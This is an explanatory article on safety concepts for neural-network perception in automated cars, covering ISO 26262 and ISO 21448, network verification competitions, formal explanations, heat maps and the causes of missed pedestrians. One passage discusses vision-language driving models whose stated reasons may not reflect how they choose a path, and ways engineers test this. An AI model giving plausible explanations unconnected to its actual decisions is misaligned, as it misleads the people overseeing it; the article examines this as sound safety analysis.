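# Safety concepts for deep-learning perception in automated driving when the network cannot be formally explained

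## How automated cars perceive the road, and what a safety concept is

In automated driving, a computer system steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. The system must continuously track its surroundings, including where the lane goes, which signs apply and who is about to cross. Developers now use deep neural networks for much of this perception. These are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings, adjusted by training on example data. Nobody can derive such a network's behaviour from a specification or prove it correct for every road scene, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill that person. Engineers therefore design the rest of the vehicle on the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. Their plan for doing this is called the safety concept.

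### From camera image to braking

Suppose an automated car is driving through a city at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans into its lane, 25 metres ahead.

A camera behind the windscreen records perhaps 20 frames a second. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 6.2 million numbers. Many cars also carry radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and some carry lidar, which works similarly but uses laser pulses. The camera frame goes to the perception network, a deep neural network that turns sensor data into objects, classes, positions or drivable space. Fusion software then merges the results from several sensors and successive frames into one list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software predicts where each object will go and computes a path and a speed for the car, and control software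 converts these into brake pressure and steering angle. ISO 21448, a safety standard for vehicles that depend on sensing, shortens this chain to sense, plan and act (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

The car travels at 13.9 metres per second. If full braking begins half a second after the first frame that shows the pedestrian, the car covers 6.9 metres during the delay. If the brakes then slow it at 8 m/s², a good value for a dry road, it covers another v²/2a = 12.1 metres while braking. It stops after 19 metres, six metres short of the pedestrian.

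The car covers those six metres in 0.43 seconds, so it can tolerate a single bad frame but not a long run of them. If the network fails to report the pedestrian in the first eight frames, the car still stops with less than half a metre to spare. If the failure lasts a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

### How developers train a network, and what comes out of it

A perception network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. It takes in pixel values and outputs numbers that engineers interpret as objects. The steps use adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them.

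The usual method is supervised training. People first label a large set of recorded images by drawing a box around every pedestrian, car and sign and naming its class. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. A common loss for the class is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the score the network gave the correct class. A pedestrian with a score of 0.9 adds a loss of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next images. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, which is one reason the finished network is so hard to explain.

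Training minimises a network's average error across the training examples. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that standard loss functions weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers weigh an event by its severity as well as its frequency. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement therefore counts as much as missing one 15 metres ahead in the lane. Developers can correct for this by giving dangerous cases a larger weight in the loss, or by including them in training more often than they occur on the road.

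Developers divide their labelled data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions and choosing settings, and a test set held back for a final estimate of the error rate. All of this data is a sample of the traffic the car will meet. The test error rate is therefore an approximation, as Abrecht and colleagues stress, and it can be systematically off, for instance if most of the recording drives took place on dry afternoons.

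A detector is a network that finds objects in each frame and outputs them as a list. Each entry has a box (four numbers for position and size in the image), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other perception networks assign each pixel a class, such as road, kerb or person, or estimate how each pixel moves from one frame to the next.

Software after the detector usually keeps only the entries whose score exceeds a threshold, perhaps 0.5. If the pedestrian between the vans scores 0.35, the software drops the entry, and the planning software receives the same input as for an empty road. This is a miss, or false negative, meaning that the network fails to report a relevant object. Developers cannot eliminate misses just by lowering the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would recover this pedestrian, but it would also let through shadows and posters with similar scores, and these phantom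 objects can be dangerous too. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

### Who takes over when something goes wrong

The danger of a missed detection depends partly on whether a person is also watching the road. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, which specify who performs the fallback, meaning who takes over the driving or brings the car to a safe stop. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver performs the fallback and must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a user who may be busy with something else must be ready to take over within a suitable time. At Levels 4 and 5, the system performs the fallback. If it cannot continue the trip safely, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition.

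The car in the example is a Level 4 car, with nobody at the wheel. A Level 3 user would hardly help, because at 50 km/h the car covers the 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. That is very little time to look up from a film, grasp the situation and brake.

Up to Level 4, a system drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, time-of-day and traffic conditions its developers designed it for. For the example car, these might be city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow. ISO also includes conditions of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the capability of its sensors. A response is needed when the car is about to leave its ODD. An ODD exit is comparatively easy to detect because the car can often use a map or a rain sensor.

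A missed pedestrian is harder to handle. In ISO's definition, a fallback follows a failure, or the detection of a weakness or of potentially hazardous behaviour. The detector that gave the pedestrian a score of 0.35 has not broken down and sends no error message, so the fallback starts only if another component detects the miss.

### Hazard, risk, safety goal, safety concept

Safety engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses. A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as not braking for a pedestrian in its path. A detector score of 0.35 for that pedestrian is an event inside one component, and it may not lead to a hazard if the radar also finds the pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since no vehicle reaches zero risk, the standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO defines unreasonable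 risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. A safety goal is a top-level requirement that addresses a hazard, for example that the car shall brake in time for any pedestrian who enters its path at a distance where braking can still prevent a collision.

A safety concept sets out how a vehicle is to meet its safety goals. The term comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions. According to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the software maker Ansys that reproduces the standard's wording, a functional safety concept specifies the safety requirements, their assignment to parts of the system, and the interaction needed to meet the safety goals. Under Part 3 of the standard, engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and their risks, and set safety goals before they write the concept. For automated driving, it makes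 sense to define a safety concept more broadly as the set of safety requirements, their allocation to parts of the system, and the measures that keep risk acceptable when a part fails or works poorly.

In the example, a safety concept could contain requirements like these:

- The detector reports a pedestrian in the lane after no more than eight missed frames.
- The radar tracks anything that moves into the lane, whatever the detector reports.
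- The planning software lowers the speed beside parked vans that block the view.
- A monitor, a component that runs while the vehicle drives, raises an alarm when the perception output does not deserve trust, and the alarm starts the fallback.

Only the requirement on the detector depends on the network working correctly. Most of the work in a safety concept goes into requirements that don't depend on the network.

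### ISO 26262: harm from a malfunction

ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, current edition 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a flipped memory bit or a cracked solder joint. Others come from systematic errors in design or programming, which affect every car in the production series.

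Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that this means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. A rating of QM, below A, means that ordinary quality management suffices. The ASIL determines how strict the development methods and safety measures have to be, but it does not set a permissible failure rate for software.

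Suppose a fault in the perception computer freezes the camera image, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. A collision at 50 km/h can be fatal (S3), the car routinely drives near pedestrians (E4), and nobody is at the wheel (C3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. In a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, assessors might judge that most drivers would brake in time (C2), which would make it ASIL C. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety agency, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that the ASIL of some hazards varies with the level of automation. They also treated operator inattention as a foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2, which is a reason to be sparing with favourable controllability ratings.

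An established measure against hardware faults is to run the same program on two processors and compare their outputs at every cycle. The comparison reveals a flipped bit in either processor. It does not help with the pedestrian scored at 0.35, because two working processors that run the same network on the same image both output 0.35.

### ISO 21448: harm from a car that works as built

The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) stated that the standard did not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. The 2018 scope no longer contains that sentence, but it still limits the standard to malfunctioning behaviour. This limit rests on the assumption that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out faithfully. That assumption works well enough for a brake controller but not for a detector, which can compute every step correctly and still miss a person.

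ISO 21448 covers this gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a component that works as built but does not perform well enough in some situations. It can lie in the specification, as with an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or in technical performance, as with a sensor of limited range. It shows only when something in the scene triggers it, such as a dark coat in front of a dark van. ISO adapted the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so that it covers the vehicle's behaviour whether or not anything is broken.

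Instead of an ASIL, ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion, a limit on residual risk or error rate that developers must show the system meets. ISO's examples include a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, which developers would take from traffic statistics. To argue that the system meets the criterion, they set a validation target, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

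Several events can keep the example car from braking. They are sorted below according to the overview in ISO's introduction to ISO 21448.

| What happens in the example | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A camera cable breaks and the image freezes | Hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error drops every second frame | Software fault | ISO 26262 |
| The detector gives a pedestrian in a dark coat a score of 0.35 | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
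| The specification and the labels omit people who kneel in the road | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker tampers with the car's software | Security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Most perception errors occur when the hardware works properly but the network gets the scene wrong, as when it misses a person who is kneeling or wearing a dark coat. Nobody seems to have published a count, but any detector misses some of the pedestrians in a large and varied test set, even on a working computer in a laboratory. Every car that uses the network has the same weaknesses. Faults in cables and memory add to these errors, but the industry has decades of practice in catching such faults.

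The border between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is less sharp than the table suggests. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, since it results from design decisions, but separates the two because the remedies differ. A programmer can find and correct the line of code that drops every second frame, but no line of code is responsible for the 0.35. Developers can collect more images of dark coats, add a sensor, or restrict the ODD, but the network will still have some rate of misses. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on this division.

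Engineers therefore have to plan for a car that drives towards a pedestrian while every component passes its self-test. They have to work out how to arrange requirements, other sensors and a fallback around the network so that the vehicle stays safe when the network misses someone. They also have to find something to measure while the car is driving that would reveal the miss within the 0.4 seconds in which an alarm still prevents the collision.

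## What a formal explanation would be, and why perception networks lack one

The example car also contains software that engineers can explain completely. Its brake controller receives the car's speed v and the distance d to an obstacle, and must command a deceleration of at least v²/(2d), which is 3.9 m/s² at 50 km/h and 25 metres. An engineer can write this requirement as a formula, read the short program that implements it, and prove that the program meets the formula for every permitted speed and distance.

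Nobody can do this for the detector that gave the pedestrian a score of 0.35. People call such a network unverified, unexplainable or a black box, often without distinguishing between four different things.

| | What it would be for the pedestrian detector | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | A mathematical condition that fixes the right output for every possible image | Only in fragments |
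| Proof of a property | A derivation that the network meets one stated condition for all inputs in a stated range | For small networks and narrow ranges |
| Formal explanation of an output | A minimal set of pixel values that forces the output, whatever the other pixels are | In principle, but not usefully for camera images |
| Heuristic explanation | A heat map or a list of concepts that suggests what influenced the output | Yes, without a guarantee |

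Having one of these does not imply having the others. Researchers can prove a property of a network even if nobody has specified its task. If the network wrongly reports an empty road, a formal explanation can still correctly identify a set of pixel values that forced that output.

### Specifying "pedestrian"

A formal specification of the detector's task would determine whether any given array of 6.2 million numbers shows a pedestrian and where. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) doubt that anyone can write one. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also rely on examples. It is unclear, for instance, whether "pedestrian" includes someone on a kick scooter, a reflection in a shop window, or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. The people who label training images decide such cases by instruction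 and habit, and the network learns from their labels.

Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so software can discard a detection that is too tall. Such rules can help filter out phantom objects, but this doesn't help detect the pedestrian between the vans, because a condition that every pedestrian must meet cannot reveal that the detector has missed one.

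Engineers could read the code of a hand-written pedestrian detector, but they would still have no complete formula to check it against. The missing specification comes from the task, and using a neural network adds the separate problem of unreadable weights.

### How a verifier proves a property

Without a full specification, researchers can still prove narrower properties. The one they study most is local robustness. Take an image x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same output for every image x′ that satisfies

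|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in this work, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Testing cannot settle the question, because a colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and three options for each make 3⁸¹¹² images. A verifier is a program that analyses all of them at once.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove that a property holds for all permitted inputs to a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier represents each node by two variables, one for the sum and one for the output. The weights become linear equations, and the permitted inputs become inequalities. The verifier then adds the negation of the property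 and searches for values that satisfy all of this at once. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property is proved.

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU nodes and the output y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. The verifier searches for a case with y > 1. Each node is either active, with output equal to its input, or inactive, with output zero. This gives four combinations, each with only linear constraints, which the simplex algorithm can decide. If the first node is active and the second inactive, then y = x, which is at most 1. The other three combinations all force x = 0 and y = 0. No combination allows y > 1, so the property holds.

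A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive nodes. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists. Their algorithm, Reluplex, splits into cases only at nodes where it has to. Many later tools first compute the range of values each node can take. In the small network above, restricting x to between 0 and 1 makes the first node active and the second inactive, apart from the shared boundary at zero, so one combination remains instead of four. A larger ε widens the ranges and leaves more nodes undecided, which is one reason proofs cover such slight changes to an image.

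Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-warning system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes. They proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. An engineer can write "far enough away" as a range of input values because these networks take only a handful of inputs, such as speed and course. This approach doesn't carry over to a network that takes camera images, because no range of pixel values defines "a pedestrian 25 metres ahead".

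### The size of networks that verifiers handle

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. In their account of the 2025 round, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still called the verification of neural networks an open problem. Eight teams had entered, with 25 sets of problems. The 2026 round had thirteen tools and 30 sets, many of them carried over. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks of very different sizes:

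| Network in the 2026 competition | Input values | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warning | 5 | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million |

A single frame from the example car has 6.2 million input values. VGG-16, which also featured in 2025, is by far the largest image network on the list. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, so its inclusion does not mean that tools can prove it robust in general.

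The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That is impressive, but the people who set the problems had adapted many of the networks to what verifiers can handle. The transformers are unusually shallow and narrow. The competition's version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, has a much smaller core than the original and accepts images of 52 by 52 pixels. One frame from the example car holds about 770 times as many values. The property for YOLO is at least close to what a car needs. After any permitted change to the image, at least one box must still mark the same object with a sufficient score.

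Developers can also train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. When trained for ε = 2/255, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. A network of the same type trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%. Even with networks trained this way, 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

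The verifiers themselves contain errors. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The organisers would like future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### A pedestrian in an unseen costume

Suppose these limits disappeared, and a verifier proved the car's detector robust within ε = 8/255 around every image in the test set. The detector could still miss a person in a dinosaur costume who steps out from between the vans. This would not contradict the proof, which covers only images within ε of a test image.

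Each proof covers only images that differ from one test image by at most eight brightness steps in every value. The costume changes thousands of values by far more. A shift of one pixel sideways puts even a familiar pedestrian outside the proof, because a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a white van can change by 150 steps. The proofs therefore do not cover most of the ordinary variation in traffic.

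Robustness also differs from correctness. A detector that reports an empty road for every input is perfectly robust. If the network misses the pedestrian in a test image, a robustness proof for that image guarantees that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy. Researchers therefore count an image as certified only if the output is also correct.

One traffic-sign classifier in the competition, trained on German signs, was 96.5% accurate on German test images, but only 88.2% accurate on signs of the same classes in Belgium and 81.5% in China. A robustness proof around the German images would not have revealed this loss of accuracy in other countries.

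SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written by researchers and companies in Germany, makes a similar criticism. It describes the usual ε-regions as detached from the requirements of specific safety-critical applications and says they mostly ignore how much the consequences of individual errors differ.

Robustness is still worth having because sensors produce noise. Feifel's dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, shows a street scene in which a modern detector finds the pedestrian directly ahead of the car. After Feifel adds "salt and pepper" noise, the detector misses that pedestrian, though a human viewer can still find them. However, this noise turns scattered pixels black or white, which is again a far larger change than 8/255.

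### A guarantee for the whole driving loop

Another approach tries to bound how often the whole vehicle gets into danger, without proving anything about individual images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) treat the camera and network together as a black box that estimates the state of the world with random errors. They record many runs of the system, count how often each estimate occurs in each state, and put a confidence interval around each frequency. For the example car, the interval for how often the detector misses a pedestrian at 25 metres might be 2 to 6% of frames.

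These intervals, together with the known control software and equations of motion, form an interval Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and gives a range for the probability of each transition between them. A program called a model checker then computes the worst case over all the ranges, which gives an upper limit β on the probability of an unsafe run.

The model may not fit a new environment, such as another city. To check this, Peper and colleagues collect data there and compute the probability that the new error frequencies fall within the old intervals. If that probability is 1 − γ, the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

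This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, because it concerns harm. But the result is statistical and requires data from the new environment. Peper and colleagues also tested their method on two tasks that don't resemble driving on a city street: an artificial route-following task and "mountain car", a toy problem in which a simulated car must rock its way up a hill.

Errors that persist are also difficult to model, because in Peper and colleagues' formulation the environment contributes a new random draw at each time step. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 30% of frames, independently each time. Nine misses in a row, one more than the example car can tolerate, would then happen about once in 50,000 encounters. But if her dark coat causes the misses, the coat is still there in the next frame, and nine misses may be almost as likely as one. The model's state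 would need to include the coat and every other lasting cause of misses, and nobody has a complete list of those causes.

### A formal explanation of one output

The proofs so far concern what a network or vehicle will do. An engineer investigating a missed detection wants to know why the network produced one particular output. In logic, this question can be made precise with an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of input features whose values in the given input guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee.

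The formula "a and (b or c)" outputs 1 when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The explanation for this output is {a, b}, because with a and b fixed at 1, the output is 1 for either value of c. Both are needed, since setting either one to 0 while c is 0 makes the output 0. The explanation is exact, and anyone can check it.

The same method applies to a network in principle. It starts with all input values fixed, then frees one, and a verifier checks whether the output can now change. If it can, the method fixes that value again before freeing the next. One frame from the example car requires 6.2 million checks, which would take about 20 years at 100 seconds each, a common time limit in the competition.

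Faster computers and larger blocks of pixels would reduce this time, but the explanation would still have to hold whatever values the other pixels take. Suppose an engineer fixes all the pixels that show the pedestrian and frees the rest. Those can then be static, stripes, or a pattern designed to mislead the network, and some such pattern will very probably suppress the detection. To rule this out, the engineer has to fix most of the pixels in the image, and the resulting explanation shows little more than that this image produced this output.

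Limiting the free pixels to changes of at most ε means fewer pixels have to be fixed, but the explanation then holds only within the same narrow region as a robustness proof. Even a short explanation would list pixel values, such as "the red value of pixel (812, 440) is 93", when the engineer wants one in terms of coats, legs and shadows.

### Heat maps and concepts

Heuristic explanations are easier to read than formal ones but lack their guarantee. A heat map, for example, colours each pixel by its apparent influence on the output. One way to make a heat map is to alter each pixel or patch in turn and record how much the score changes.

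A heat map made by changing one input at a time can mislead, as the formula above shows. When a, b and c are all 1, changing a turns the output to 0, but changing only b or only c has no effect because the other is enough. The heat map would therefore mark only a. Yet a = 1 does not guarantee an output of 1, since the output is 0 if b and c are both 0. The formal explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}. A detector that can recognise a person by either head or legs may have the same structure, and a heat map could then leave both unmarked.

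Concept analysis searches a network's inner layers for concepts that people have names for, such as "eye". In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) trains a simple linear model on the output of one inner layer to find such a concept from a few labelled examples. The model's weights form a vector that represents the concept in that layer. Engineers can then check rules that mention eyes even though the detector never outputs them. In Schwalbe's example, eyes usually belong to an obstacle, so if the linear model finds an eye where the detector detects nothing, something is probably wrong. Such rules exposed a substantial number of errors in her experiments, and they can also serve as a monitor during driving.

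This is useful evidence, but it is not an explanation. The linear model shows that a layer contains information about eyes, but not that the later layers use it. The linear model can also be wrong, and like the detector, it was trained on examples.

### Why safety engineers need another route

The case for a different kind of safety evidence can be set out in four steps:

1. Conventional software assurance traces each safety requirement to the code that implements it, and engineers check the code against the requirement.
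2. A trained perception network has no such trace.
3. A car that relies on the network still needs evidence that it is acceptably safe.
4. The evidence must therefore come from somewhere other than this trace.

Salay and colleagues' analysis of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 supports the first two steps. The standard assumes that developers specify each component's behaviour completely and verify every refinement against that specification. A safety argument can then link the code's behaviour back through the design and safety requirements to the hazards. A training set breaks this link because it stands in for the specification and is necessarily incomplete. Training fits the network to the examples in that set, so a good fit does not independently verify the network's behaviour on other inputs.

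They also judged that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software components do not apply to machine learning at all. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes, for instance, has no meaning for a table of weights. Other techniques still apply, such as fault injection, which engineers can do by breaking a network's connections or changing its weights at random.

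Salay and colleagues qualify the second step themselves, noting that part of the trace remains. The requirement to identify pedestrians can be traced to a hazard in the normal way, and developers can specify what the training data must contain and check that it does. But the trace breaks between the data and the trained weights. No identifiable group of weights implements "detect people in dark coats", so nobody can inspect such a group to see whether it is correct.

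This conclusion means only that a familiar form of evidence is unavailable, not that the network is unsafe. Salay and colleagues suspect that perception may require machine learning, since people also learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, so keeping networks out of cars may not be a практical way to avoid the problem. They recommend partial specifications, requirements on training data and, at high ASILs, fault tolerance, for instance a second pedestrian recogniser with a different model and different training data. They argue that better data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough.

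### Objections

Nobody can trace a human driver's decision to brake through the brain, and a driving examiner does not try. This is a good objection to the view that safety requires a formal explanation, but it is not evidence that a perception network is safe. A driving test can be short because examiners know a great deal about people in general. They can assume that someone who notices pedestrians in coats will also notice one in a dinosaur costume, and will not lose sight of a person because of a few black and white dots. Feifel's noisy street scene shows that the same inference fails for a detector, so a network needs much more testing than a learner driver.

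A more technical objection is that developers can build networks to be understandable from the start. Feifel does this with a detector that recognises body parts. During training, the loss pulls internal representations of the same part together and pushes those of different parts apart. The trained network compares what it finds in the image with a stored vector for each part, so an engineer can see which parts supported a detection. Feifel reports that this structure also helped the network adapt to real streets after training on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones.

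Such a network restores some understanding and probably makes errors easier to diagnose. If the detector misses the person in the costume, the engineer may learn that it found no legs. But the layers that turn pixels into "leg" are as opaque as before, and nobody has specified what counts as a leg or a pedestrian. Feifel bases his safety argument on measured detection errors and on measures of how well the concepts work, not on a proof.

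Driving models that combine vision and language output a planned path with a sentence such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping out", but that sentence is not a formal explanation. It is another output of the network, which can learn to produce plausible reasons from examples, whether or not those reasons have anything to do with how it arrives at the path.

Engineers can test this by erasing the pedestrian from the image and checking whether the sentence still mentions her. If the model produces the sentence before the path, they can also replace the sentence with "the road is clear" and check whether the path changes. If the path stays the same, the original sentence had little or no influence on the driving in that scene. If it changes, the words matter there, but the engineers still don't know what in the image led the network to produce them.

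Even a sentence that faithfully explains the car's path would not help much when the network fails to detect something. If it misses the pedestrian between the vans, the faithful explanation for driving on would be that the road looks clear. The car would still hit her, even though the explanation matched its path.

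## How a perception network fails

When a perception network misses a pedestrian, the causes usually go back to its training. ISO 21448 describes these causes as a chain. A functional insufficiency in the trained network does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene that activates it. The network then produces a wrong or missing output, called an output insufficiency, which may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

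### An unfamiliar stop sign

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a stop sign that looks unlike any sign in the network's training data. The network cannot generalise to such signs (the functional insufficiency). When the car reaches one at a junction (the triggering condition), the network does not recognise it (the output insufficiency), and the car drives on without stopping (the hazardous behaviour).

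In a variant of the example, the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires drivers to stop. The output is wrong, but the car stops, so an engineer who watched only the car would not notice the error. The weakness remains, and the next unfamiliar sign may expose it.

The same output insufficiency can have different causes. A network can miss a stop sign because the sign is unfamiliar or, in an example from Abrecht and colleagues, because of a manipulated patch in the scene. More training images of unusual signs would help in the first case but would probably do little in the second. Engineers therefore need to know why an output is missing before they choose a remedy.

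The chain can also be written as a product of probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the example car meets a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark van once per 100 km, that the detector misses one in 50 of these pedestrians for too long, and that the rest of the vehicle fails to compensate for one in 1,000 of these misses. The car then behaves hazardously once per 100 × 50 × 1,000 = 5 million km. Engineers can reduce any of the three factors by restricting the ODD, improving the network or adding other sensors. But they must measure the last factor in situations where the detector has failed, because whatever hides the pedestrian from the camera may also hide her from another sensor.

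### The Bosch list of safety concerns

Engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch have tried to list where functional insufficiencies come from. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, named nine "safety concerns". Some of these cause errors directly, while others, such as incomprehensible behaviour, make errors hard to find. Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen and sorted them by origin:

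| Origin | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Limits on specifying the ODD; insufficient coverage of the ODD; shift over time |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and the data in the car |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of design choices in training; poor uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
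| Evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The list of safety concerns grew mostly because one concern, that the data might not represent the real world, was split into four. Two concerns are new: the side effects of training choices and the mismatch between intention, specification and implementation. Abrecht and colleagues think the open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated car. For example, a hand-written pedestrian detector would also encounter pedestrians its programmers had not anticipated.

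Problems with the data can make a network look better than it is. Video frames recorded a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the test partly measures how well the network remembers its training data. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to only one of the sets.

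### The open world

An ODD description uses words such as "rain", "junction" and "pedestrian", but the network receives pixels. Engineers can add the lighting, the road surface and the colour of people's clothes to the description, but they cannot specify individual pixel values because the number of combinations is practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues therefore use the ODD description mainly to plan where and when to record data. Recordings from many real streets also contain details that nobody thought to specify and that a test track or simulator may lack.

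Even a large recording misses many rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange street scene, each of which occurs on average once in 10 million km. A developer who records 1 million km will capture about 95 kinds and miss the other 905. A car using a network trained on that recording will then meet one of the missing kinds about once every 11,000 km, roughly a year of private driving. Scenes that are negligible individually therefore matter in combination, which is known as the long-tail problem.

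If engineers stage such scenes for the test set, its error rate no longer predicts the error rate on the road, because the test images are no longer a random sample of what the car will encounter. Engineers can put the staged scenes in a separate test set, but Willers and colleagues point out that engineers can hardly know in advance which scenes are unusual for the network. The network responds to patterns of pixels, so it might easily recognise the person in the dinosaur costume and miss someone in an ordinary coat in front of a particular wall. Rare scenes are not always difficult, and some common ones are difficult for any camera, for example when a van hides most of a person.

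A data set also becomes outdated. Abrecht and colleagues note that many data sets did not contain electric scooters when these appeared on the streets, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. This error can matter even though the detector has found the person. If the planning software assumes a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second and the scooter moves at 5.5, the rider is four metres from the predicted position after one second.

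Fashions and seasons change what the camera records, and the camera ages. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to monitor the system in the field after its release. Willers and colleagues recommend that cars send new kinds of data to a data centre, where developers train and validate a new version of the network before installing it. They see problems with letting the network learn in the car, where there are few reliable labels and too little computing power to validate the result.

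### Weaknesses of the network itself

A network is brittle if small changes to its input that don't alter the meaning of the scene cause large changes in its output. Abrecht and colleagues cite an example in which researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then classified the monkey as a person. Presumably it had learned to associate guitars with people.

Brittleness also shows up in video, where a detector may find a pedestrian in one frame, lose her in the next and find her again. This flicker is a problem for the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame. Suppose the tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row, and the detector finds the pedestrian in half of all frames, independently each time. The tracker then needs 14 frames on average instead of three. At 20 frames per second, the extra 11 frames take 0.55 seconds,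 but the example car has only 0.43 seconds to spare. If detections and misses alternated strictly, the tracker would never accept her. Developers can relax the rule, but the tracker will then accept more phantom objects.

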